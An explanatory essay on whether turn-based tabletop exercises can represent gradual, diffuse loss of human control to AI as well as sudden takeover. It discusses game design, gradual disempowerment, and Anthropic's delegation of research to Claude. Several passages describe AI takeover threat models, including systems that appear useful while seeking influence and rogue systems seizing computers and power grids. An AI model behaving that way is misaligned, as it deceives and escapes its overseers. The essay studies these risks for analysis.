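# How Tabletop Exercises Represent Gradual Loss of Control to AI

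## Tabletop exercises and two ways of losing control

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which people play roles and decide how to act as a scenario unfolds. Armed forces, emergency agencies and companies use them to test plans, train staff and think through events that have not happened. *How Can the Coast Guard Use Gaming?* (Tingstad, Wong and Savitz, 2020) dates gaming in the American military to the years shortly after the Civil War and lists the Federal Reserve and the American Red Cross among its present users. More recently, researchers and policy groups have run exercises about artificial intelligence. Players represent governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves, and a few turns cover several years of the future.

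Many of these exercises concern a loss of human control over AI, which could happen suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss of control results from a short, identifiable event, such as an AI system seizing power. A gradual loss of control results from many small changes, none of them decisive alone, such as firms leaving more decisions to AI systems, officials deferring to automated advice, and habits and opinions shifting. People who design and study these exercises disagree about whether a format built from roles and turns can represent the gradual kind. If it cannot, players may come away with a distorted picture of how AI could go wrong.

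### How an exercise runs

The facilitator opens a session by describing the state of the world in the scenario, handing out background material and assigning roles. According to *Gaming Gray Zone Tactics* (Wasser, Oberholtzer and colleagues, 2019), a RAND Corporation report on games about Russian pressure short of war, each team then usually discusses its situation and decides what to do. An expert control team collects the teams' decisions, works out how they interact and rules on their effects. The person or rule that determines these effects is called the adjudicator, and in small exercises this is often the facilitator.

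Suppose each turn represents three months, and the scenario opens with an AI company announcing a system that can do most of the company's own research. The company's player puts the system to work internally. The player for the American government demands access to it, and the player for China orders an attempt to steal it. The adjudicator rules that the theft fails and that the company's lawyers stall the government, then describes the world three months later. That description opens the next turn. The facilitator may also introduce prepared events, called injects, to push play towards the session's objectives.

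After the last turn, the players discuss what happened. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), written for exercises on cybersecurity and similar emergencies, calls this discussion a hot wash and schedules it immediately after play. Players and facilitators ask whether the exercise met its objectives, what went well and which gaps need attention. This discussion probably shapes much of what participants later remember as the lesson of the game.

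Some tabletop exercises are simpler than this. *AP HSEEP TTX in a Box EDT Instructions* describes a kit for emergency planners in which a facilitator uses slides to lead players through scenario modules and discussion questions, while evaluators compare the players' actions with a list of expected actions. Tingstad and colleagues treat adjudication as one of the defining features of a game, and they class tabletop exercises as distinct from wargames, though similar in some elements. AI exercises generally have both turns and rulings, so "game" and "tabletop exercise" fit them equally well.

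Games differ most in how the adjudicator reaches a ruling, and Wasser and colleagues distinguish three types:

- A free-form game has few rules, and an expert adjudicator judges outcomes case by case.
- In a matrix game the players argue for and against an action's success, and the adjudicator weighs the arguments. If the Russian team tries to hack French voting machines, for instance, the other teams might reply that France votes largely on paper; the adjudicator then sets a probability of success and rolls a die.
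- A structured game has written rules and physical pieces, such as cards and a board, which determine the outcomes.

Free-form play is the default for political subjects because many designers doubt that rules can capture politics and economics. The players and the adjudicator then have to supply the complexity themselves. For example, a slow decline in public trust affects a free-form game only if someone thinks of it and the adjudicator still remembers it two turns later. A structured game can use a track, which is a number that records a slowly changing condition from turn to turn, but the designer has to decide beforehand what changes the number and by how much. Wasser and colleagues found their early, looser games hard to adjudicate consistently, and their players and umpires struggled to follow actions that built up over time.

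### Sudden and gradual loss of control

Most writing on AI catastrophe has concerned the sudden kind. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The stock example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Almost any goal gives such a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. It therefore takes over computers, factories and power grids, and each gain makes the next one easier. An observer could identify the system responsible and roughly the day it happened.

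Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), thought this picture was probably wrong. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a failure in two parts. The first arises because the goals that are easy to measure differ from the goals that matter. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help the voter work out what is true. Machine learning widens that gap because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for those that improve the measured figure. For a while people notice the problems and patch the measures. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and companies, police forces and legislatures pursue figures that no longer reflect anything people want. Christiano doubted that there would be "any discrete point where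 consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

The second part is more violent. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave usefully only as long as that brings them influence. Once society depended on these systems too heavily to recover if they failed together, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off a cascade in which one automated system after another stopped behaving as intended. Christiano also described a possible version without visible destruction, in which military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared mass delegation to creating 100 billion employees who do all the work. By then, he said, people have made a collective system more powerful than themselves and can no longer undo the change.

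Kasirzadeh calls the slower route the accumulative hypothesis. Smaller AI-related disruptions build up over time and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments dealing with breakdowns at home cannot organise a joint response. The collapse originates in many ordinary systems, each harmful only within its own part of society, rather than in the single superintelligent system of the decisive hypothesis.

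Kasirzadeh's gradual story therefore ends with a crisis, as does the second half of Christiano's. A game that opened on the night of the blackouts would represent that crisis well, but the years that made it fatal would appear only in the briefing papers. Some accounts of gradual loss of control include no such crisis.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of this kind. It begins with why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The paper puts more weight on the less visible fact that none of these institutions has ever been able to run without people.

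About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Firms mostly make what people want because people earn wages and can pay for it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its security services with people, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Ideas and customs need human attention to spread, and a custom that ruins the community practising it tends to disappear with that community. The clearest evidence for the argument comes from states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them.

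AI weakens each of these dependencies. A firm that keeps strict human oversight of its decisions falls behind a competitor that delegates them to faster and cheaper systems. As wages shrink, people have less purchasing power and so less influence over the market. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier sketch by Critch and Russell in which automated companies come to trade mainly with one another and lose any commercial reason to protect human well-being. A state that taxes the profits of AI has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content, and automated police can be relied on to carry out its orders. In culture, AI systems begin to write, select and eventually consume much of what circulates, so an ideology that harms its human followers could keep spreading without them.

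Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may fail to correct each other, because the links between them carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence, and fixing a problem in one often shifts it to another. For example, voters could make the state tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. This would protect household incomes, but citizens would come to depend on the state for money instead of supplying its revenue, at the moment when the state needs them least. If the state polices AI-made culture to protect its citizens, it gains power over what they think of the state. Stronger democratic control leaves government more exposed to any distortion of public opinion. Meanwhile, companies that profit from replacing people spend part of the profit on lobbying and shaping attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

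The milder form of this outcome, relative disempowerment, might look like success. People stay rich, the economy grows and elections continue, but people's share of actual influence falls. In the more extreme form, absolute disempowerment, AI-run activity outbids people for land and energy, and they struggle to meet even basic needs. Both forms can happen without anyone plotting them, since each AI system may do what its owner asked and each owner may be responding sensibly to competition.

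This is a threat model, an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and where someone could stop it. It rests on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparisons, and the paper lists measurements that researchers would still have to develop, such as the share of GDP that AI produces. Critics include Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that it leaves out organised resistance. A game can still represent an unproven threat model, as most games about AI takeovers do. This one is awkward to play because it contains so few moments when a particular person does a particular thing.

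### Speed and diffuseness

The word "gradual" tends to combine two questions: how long a change takes, and whether it passes through a few identifiable decisions or is diffuse, meaning that it consists of very many small decisions and no single person or body decides the whole. Slow changes are often diffuse, and fast ones often depend on a few decisions. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison between nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control and which threaten a sudden catastrophe, and climate change, which is slow and adds up the choices of everyone in the world. But a change can also be fast and diffuse, or slow and dependent on a few decisions.

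| | A few identifiable decisions | Very many small decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Weeks or months** | A superintelligent system seizes computers and power grids. Outside AI: a nuclear exchange. | Most firms and ministries leave their decisions to AI systems within a year. Outside AI: a bank run. |
| **Years or decades** | A parliament turns tax collection, then policing, then the courts over to AI systems, with one law every few years. Outside AI: a government finances a friendly party abroad until it wins office. | AI replaces human labour and judgement over a generation. Outside AI: climate change. |

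People overlook that a loss of control can be both fast and diffuse. The first part of Christiano's essay reads like the story of a long decline, but in the discussion under the essay he conceded that this was misleading. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an explosive acceleration of technology, so to an onlooker the period in which people lose control "could be pretty brief". He remarked that if the new civilisation had enclosed the sun in solar collectors by 2050, few would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He wrote that machines would openly take over soon after people lost the ability to steer, perhaps on the order of a year later. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, allows more time. He gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, and puts most of that probability between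 2030 and 2040.

These are personal guesses and don't settle how fast diffuse change would happen. On these guesses, though, a gradual loss of control could fit within the period an ordinary AI game covers. A game of eight three-month turns covers two years, which is longer than Christiano's interval. If such a game cannot represent the change he describes, the length of its turns is not the reason.

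Slowness alone is fairly easy for a designer to handle, because each turn can stand for two years instead of three months. The parliament in the table could then pass a law in each turn, and a player could propose it. Diffuseness is harder to represent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it. But a game gives each player the role of a single agent and asks for an action. If ten million managers each delegate a little more to an AI system, no player's role covers their combined choices.

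### Where the two positions part

Critics argue that tabletop exercises favour sudden events over gradual change. Participants play powerful people, have to act each turn, and need something to happen within a few hours, so the exercises tend towards coups, thefts, ultimatums and rogue systems. On this view, a participant who has watched an AI system seize power in an exercise will find that outcome easier to imagine than a slow loss of influence, and may plan or vote accordingly.

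Defenders reply that games are meant for studying crises. Tingstad and colleagues, writing about the Coast Guard rather than AI, similarly judge that wargaming is flexible but best suited to human decision-making in a crisis or conflict. A game can show how a minister behaves with two hours to act and poor information. Economists and historians have better methods for studying a labour market over twenty years, so a game has not failed if it leaves that work to them.

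The disagreement is partly about whether games do leave out gradual change. Checking this means looking at the AI exercises people have played, such as the role-playing game Intelligence Rising and the exercise that the AI Futures Project runs, and at military games about slow political pressure. Even a game that omits gradual change may do no harm if players treat it as practice for one kind of emergency and keep their views about the others. Whether it changes their beliefs is a question for psychology, and examining the games' content cannot settle it. The last dispute is about whether better design fixes the omission. Tracks, longer turns and rules for how whole populations behave can all represent diffuse change, but the designer then has to specify how trust erodes or how fast firms delegate, and players may mistake those assumptions for findings.

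## The case that turn-based games favour sudden crises

Critics of the format argue that player actions, adjudicator rulings, written rules and prepared events all introduce a coup or a theft more easily than a slow shift in who makes decisions. Even a designer who thinks gradual loss of control is the more likely danger could unintentionally run a game that ends with a rogue AI system.

### How slow change drops out of a session

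Suppose two things go wrong in the four years a game covers, and both matter equally to how the future turns out. A foreign intelligence service steals an advanced AI model, and banks gradually leave their lending decisions to AI systems until they can no longer lend without them.

The session lasts an afternoon, so the facilitator divides the four years into eight turns of six months. The theft fits inside one turn, in which a player orders it, the adjudicator rules on it and everyone hears the result. The banks' reliance on AI grows through all eight turns, but only slightly in each. A facilitator with ten sentences to describe the world after turn three will probably not use one to say that banks rely on AI slightly more than they did six months earlier.

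Players also have few actions. Six teams with two actions each per turn take 96 actions in the whole game, while the governments and companies they represent would make millions of decisions over the same four years. Players therefore pick the actions that seem to matter most. Someone playing the American president won't use one of those two actions on guidance about automated lending when the Chinese player may be about to steal a model. A real president might make the same choice, but officials would still deal with lending, whereas nobody does in the game.

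The choice of roles further limits what a game can represent. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a game they tested at more than 30 events, in which they wanted players to face hard choices "from a position of power". One version has eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Most of these people could order a theft or try to prevent one. None of them runs a bank, and adding one banker to the game could not represent the thousands who do.

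The adjudicator then has to say what happened, and can roll a die to decide whether a theft succeeded. To rule on the banks, the adjudicator would have to estimate how far their reliance had gone and whether they could still reverse it, even though no player had proposed anything that called for a ruling. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the results of the free-form version of their game depended heavily on the facilitator's own model of the world. If that model does not include lending, the banks never come up, and the players are unlikely to notice the omission.

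A game needs some conflict to keep people interested. Avin and colleagues cite earlier forecasting research for the view that role-play works best when large changes are likely and the decision makers are in conflict. Where only small changes are likely, a forecaster can extrapolate from the past, and without opponents players produce fewer surprising ideas. Both are sensible reasons for choosing a game over a spreadsheet, but they also lead designers to avoid subjects without opponents. The bank example has no opponent, so a designer who wanted to include it might add one, such as an AI company scheming to control the supply of credit. The game would then depict a deliberate plot instead of a gradual loss of control.

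The session also has to end. *When The Future Pushes Back*, by the consultancy Changeist, describes the firm's own simulations, which compress years of technological change into three hours, and compares them to escape rooms. One of the simulations is about AI governance. After three hours, people want to know how things turned out, and a seizure of power or a treaty gives them a clear outcome. A final turn in which life went on much as before, but with people having slightly less influence, would feel unfinished, even though most years of a gradual loss of control would look like that.

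The effects of these five features (turns, few actions, powerful roles, rulings, and the need for conflict and an ending) multiply. If each one halved the chance that players are still considering a slow change rather than a sudden one, to use an invented figure, the slow change would be 1/32 as likely to be under consideration by the debrief. Critics can therefore concede that each feature has only a modest effect and still argue that the combined effect is large. Their argument is weaker if the features overlap, since a player who ignores lending because they are playing a president would also have ignored it with ten actions.

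### Four slow changes at the table

#### Economic delegation

Each firm makes its own choice to delegate work to AI, partly because its competitors are doing the same, so a faithful representation needs many firms that react to each other. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, businesses automated nearly eight in ten of their interactions with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and were building it directly into their workflows.

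Tabletop exercises usually have at most one player representing business, so that player has no competitors to react to. Firms may copy each other within weeks, so a six-month turn could contain several rounds of imitation. Players see only the combined effect of those rounds, and only if the adjudicator thinks to estimate it.

#### Cultural drift

Children who grow up asking AI systems for advice may find it odd, as adults, to ask a person. Nobody decides that this should happen, and the effect appears perhaps twenty years after the cause. A game could cover twenty years with long turns, but the change in what people want is harder to represent because the players keep their present values until the last turn. A minister in 2045 who grew up in the changed culture might see nothing wrong with it, while the person playing that minister sees it as a problem.

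The need for a ruling adds to the bias towards sudden crises. An adjudicator can announce that most people now trust AI systems more than they trust each other, but the announcement presents a gradual change as a sudden event. A player responds with a public information campaign, the adjudicator rolls a die for it, and the group discusses whether it worked. In the situation the game is meant to represent, there might be no announcement, and few people might want a campaign.

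#### Bureaucratic inertia

Inertia consists largely of things that don't happen. For example, a ministry keeps an AI system it no longer trusts because buying another would take three years, or officials sign every automated decision, as the law requires, without reading it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, opens by observing that governance frameworks and education systems are struggling to keep up with AI. To represent that struggle, a game would need long delays between decisions and their effects, and many officials who carry out only part of their instructions.

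Institutions in games tend to act quickly and do what players want. A player announces a licensing system for AI models, the adjudicator rules that parliament has passed it, and it exists by the next turn. Players can in principle do nothing, as a real ministry often does in an ordinary week, but the facilitator asks every team for its actions, and doing nothing feels like wasting a turn. Changeist reports that policymakers in its simulations who try to broker moderate positions discover that "doing nothing can mean irrelevance".

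Speeding up institutions also distorts the sudden crises, because a government that can pass and enforce a law in three months of scenario time will stop some dangers that a real government would not. This hides a cause of gradual loss of control and may make emergencies look too manageable.

#### Public opinion

Public opinion depends on many people who influence one another, and it both responds to governments and constrains them. A designer can at least put a number on it, as pollsters do, but in free-form games the adjudicator often describes it in a sentence instead. In one of Avin and colleagues' games, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. In the closing description of the world in 2035, unemployment was 17.1 per cent and people were mostly content, thanks to social services such as a universal basic income.

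The ruling may be a reasonable guess, but unemployment on that scale could also produce a protest party, or contentment in some regions and fury in others. No player represented the unemployed, so nobody at the table had a reason to dispute it. The same researchers' more structured version uses one number, "world chaos", for global instability of every kind, so players cannot tell from a rise in it whether the public is frightened, angry or distracted.

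Changeist gives ordinary people a role, which is a counterexample to the claim that only powerful people get to play. Its teams are Public, Business, Policymakers, Activists and Producers, and each round they vote, with votes weighted by influence. However, a divided public becomes one team that can settle its differences in a few minutes. The simulation also presents some slow changes as triggered events, including an "Economic Lock-in Event" that redistributes power between the teams, so the effects of years of small commitments arrive in a particular round.

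### A real case of delegation without a deciding moment

Changes inside AI companies can help show whether delegation lacks a distinct moment that a game could represent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 to track how much AI research is done by AI systems. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

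Anthropic reported these figures about itself, using a prototype index it built from internal records such as chat messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-made work is risky. The boundaries between the levels are also unclear. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that the differences between fully delegating a task and working on it back and forth with a model were "subtle". The 26 per cent figure is therefore rough, but rounding is unlikely to explain a rise from almost nothing.

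Outside evidence supports the direction of the change better than the exact share. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and that fully autonomous contributions were still rare. Readers cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

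Later accounts have not updated the August share. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) still cited "about a quarter" after METR had published its assessment. Newer figures are available for computer code, a narrower measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. An opinion article in The Korea Times, *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), puts Claude's share of code contributions above 90 per cent in November.

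Claude came to lead a quarter of the research through many choices about who should write a program or run an experiment, and none of these accounts describes a meeting where someone decided on that share. Some of those choices affected later ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more, which presumably gave people a reason to delegate some of the reviewing too.

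Although Anthropic defined a threshold in advance, it is still hard to say when the company crossed it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that progress had passed the threshold.

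*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two Anthropic statements made a day apart. In a document of 9 November, Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. In a filing of 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. In a turn-based game, an adjudicator would have had to pick a turn and announce the crossing, and the players would have reacted to an event that people with access to the data could not date.

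Turn-based games may still have a natural role for someone who can slow a diffuse change, even when nobody in particular causes it. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one. A player could easily take that action. However, the promise exempts safety work, and the post objects that the company decides what counts as safety work. The promise's effect depends on many small judgements by staff, which a single ruling in the game would miss.

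### How turn length hides a threshold

Between February and August a game with three-month turns would have had two turns. Whether players notice a change depends on how its pace compares with the length of a turn, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI systems make 5 per cent of an economy's important decisions. The odds, meaning AI's share divided by the human share, are 5/95, or about 0.053. They double every year. After two years the odds are 0.21, which corresponds to a share of 17 per cent. The same rule produces the following shares at the end of each turn:

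| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-year turns** | 5% | 17% | 46% | 77% | 93% |
| **Three-month turns** | 5% | 5.9% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% |

Suppose that once AI makes 60 per cent of the decisions, people can no longer take them back in practice. At that share the odds are 1.5, or 28.5 times their starting value. That takes slightly less than five doublings, so the economy reaches this point after about 4.8 years.

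With two-year turns, players learn after year four that AI makes 46 per cent of the decisions. People still make most of them, and another problem probably looks more urgent. At the next update, two years later, AI's share is 77 per cent. The chance to reverse the change disappeared about 14 months earlier, in the middle of a turn, when nobody could act. The players experience a process that took years as a sudden shock, and may remember it that way.

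With three-month turns, the share rises by about one percentage point at a time, and nothing seems to be happening. A game of eight turns ends at 17 per cent, and players would need to reach the twentieth turn to cross the 60 per cent threshold. With long turns, the share passes that threshold between one turn and the next.

A free-form adjudicator, who has no formula, could do worse. One who saw the share rise from 5 to 17 per cent in the first two-year turn and added the same amount each turn would announce about 55 per cent after year eight. Under the assumed rule, the share would by then be 93 per cent, and the point of no practical return would have passed more than three years earlier.

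The result depends heavily on the pace the designer assumes. Taken at face value, Anthropic's ratings imply that the odds that Claude was leading a piece of research rose at least 34-fold in six months. At that speed, delegation in the invented economy would go from 5 to 24 to 65 per cent in two three-month turns, and players could hardly miss the change. One AI company is a poor guide to a whole economy, which includes hospitals, courts and family firms. But a designer who expects fast delegation has much less reason to worry about short turns than one who expects it to take a generation.

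### What turns cause and what designers choose

Much of the turn-length problem comes from keeping all turns the same length. Perla and Markowitz point out in *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* (2009), a study for the US Naval War College, that one move can represent any amount of time and that moves within a game can differ in length. A designer could run two two-year turns and then switch to three-month turns. The players would see 46, 50, 54, 59 and 63 per cent, and would have several chances to act before the threshold. The designer would have to know roughly where the threshold was, though, and a real economy may not have a sharp one.

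Long turns can still represent slow change well if it has no sharp threshold. The sequence 5, 17, 46, 77, 93, for example, shows a clear trend. Turns obscure more about fast events, since a two-year turn reduces a week-long coup to a single ruling and players learn little about how the week went. Dividing time into turns therefore hides events whose speed doesn't suit the turn length, and this alone cannot explain a preference for crises. A continuously running clock would not remove the problem either, since Perla and Markowitz consider the two methods essentially the same.

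The limit on actions comes from the session's length and from what designers count as an action. Perla and Markowitz hold that players' actions in a stretch of game time should realistically, if abstractly, represent what real commanders and forces could do in that time. If a turn represents two years, an action could reasonably be a standing policy, such as requiring banks to keep enough trained staff to lend without AI. The turn format doesn't require dramatic moves, though many players will still prefer them.

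The usual choice of powerful roles is also a habit. In Avin and colleagues' free-form games, players chose their own roles, including health officials, academics and advocacy groups, and each turn represented one or two years. Religion and new social movements came up in at least one game. This is only modest evidence against the critics, because a list of topics does not show how much time players spent on each.

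Role-play also does not require an enemy. Avin and colleagues cite Parson's three conditions for using it: the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several agents, their options are poorly understood, and many complex organisations may have to work together. Gradual loss of control meets all three at least as well as a coup does. The requirement that large changes be likely does not exclude it either, since a slow change can be very large by the end.

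Some of the preference for events may come from the people who design and play the games, who would have it in any format. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before the full automation of AI research. Anthropic's report had no turns or players, but it still focused on full automation and missed the period leading up to it.

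The critics' strongest argument concerns role-play more than turns. Perla and Markowitz write that the substance of a game lies only in its players' decision processes. If they are right, a change that no player decides on is part of the setting, and players can only respond to someone else's account of it. Longer turns and lower-ranking roles do not change this, although they give players more chances to respond.

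If this analysis is correct, the tendency towards sudden crises should vary with a game's design. It should be strongest in short free-form games about presidents and chief executives, where slow change depends on the adjudicator remembering to include it, and weaker in games with varied roles and written rules for how whole populations behave. If the tendency is similar across all these designs, it probably comes from the players and designers.

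## The case for building games around crises

Defenders of crisis games can accept most of the critics' account of how slow change gets left out of a session. They conclude from this that designers should use games only to study decisions, and study diffuse change with other methods.

### A tool for studying decisions

*So a Wargamer and a Black Swan Walk into a Bar* (Perla, 2008), by the American defence analyst Peter Perla, gives a widely used definition of a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare in which the flow of events "shapes, and is shaped by" the decisions that human players make as those events unfold. A computer simulation without players does not qualify, however detailed. NATO's wargaming handbook similarly requires players who make decisions, obstacles created by the game's mechanics, and feedback on the results.

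Perla says that wargaming is "not universally applicable". He recommends it for questions about human behaviour and leaves the more technical and predictable matters to mathematical methods. One game resembles a single run of a psychological experiment. Perla points out that nobody can replay a game and change only the dice, because the players have learned from the first attempt.

Playing a scenario only once is a serious limitation in the example of banks that gradually leave their lending to AI systems. An economist could model those banks, run the model a thousand times and find out which assumptions matter most. If eight people play the same scenario once and the banks lose control, nobody can tell whether the assumptions or the choice of players caused that result.

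However, Perla's division of labour leaves a gap, because gradual loss of control cannot be predicted the way fuel consumption can. It depends on small decisions, such as whether a regulator believes a warning and whether any bank is willing to slow down before the others. Under Perla's definition, events also affect what players decide. A finance minister who discovers in turn five that nobody on the staff can still assess a loan has a decision to make, even though no player caused the problem. The definition therefore allows a game in which slow change limits what players can do, though not one that consists entirely of slow change.

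### Starting at the choice

Defenders also argue that slow trends matter mainly through the choices they eventually force. One of Perla's examples is the debt crisis of 1982, when several Latin American countries defaulted together and large American banks lost nearly all the money they had ever made. The banks had made those loans over years, but once the defaults began, bankers and finance ministers had to act quickly. A game could open with the first default and cover the years of lending in a one-page briefing.

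The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, designed its exercise this way. It follows the project's scenario *AI 2027* and opens in April 2027, when an American company has built an AI system that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. According to the project's *About Us* page, this is the last moment in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, and major governments will consider extreme moves after it.

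*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a written scenario from the AI Futures Project, treats public opinion similarly. Anger about unemployment grows in the background for months before an AI system's faulty software update kills four hospital patients. Protests follow, and Congress passes a bill it had long debated. A game could start the day after the deaths and still include most of the politics.

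But the opening date also determines what players can still change. A game that starts with the defaults of 1982 cannot show a banker what it would have taken to lend less in 1978. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that in the scenario's darker ending, people pass the point of no return around the end of 2027, but the AI systems do not openly take over until 2030. Life seems basically fine for many people in between. A game that opened with the visible takeover would start more than two years after players could have prevented it.

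Opening the game in April 2027 avoids this mistake because the project has a view about when its scenario becomes irreversible. Gradual disempowerment has no comparable date. In its milder form, in which people stay rich and elections continue, it may never force a choice, which would leave the designer with no obvious starting point.

### How much time there may be

If AI research speeds itself up enough, AI systems far more capable than people could arrive before habits, institutions and labour markets have changed much. There might then be time only for a sudden loss of control.

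Lifland's forecasts tend to support this view. He measures from the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. His median estimate is that superintelligence follows two years later, although he gives about a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more. He considers the slower scenarios plausible but told AXRP that they feel "less pressing" because people can deal with them later.

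In 2026, the AI Futures Project brought forward its estimates of when that clock starts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median estimate of its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A later update put real progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

That update also estimates the date from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest credible value, growth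 at the same rate would take about 44 months. The estimate therefore ranges from under two years to nearly four, depending on the present uplift, which researchers have not measured well.

Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took some reassurance from this, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They revised their model to include the time needed to train a new system before software improvements take effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

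*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI systems that help with the research. The paper measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in another. If the combined elasticity exceeds 1, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent, and the acceleration sustains itself.

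They tentatively calculate that this requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each one-point gain has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

In a simplified calculation based on estimates the paper cites, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points. At 9 per cent per point, research productivity rises about 1.75-fold. If discoveries increase in proportion to productivity, they fall short of the 2.7-fold rise needed to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate, so its growth slows unless companies add people or computing power.

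Companies are adding both, so progress can still be fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Their result is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They say the 9 per cent figure has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Shortages of power, capital or computing for experiments could prevent one, as could political restrictions.

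AI may also improve faster at AI research than at other work. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This supports building games around crises, since banks and ministries may not have delegated much to AI by the time a crisis begins in an AI company.

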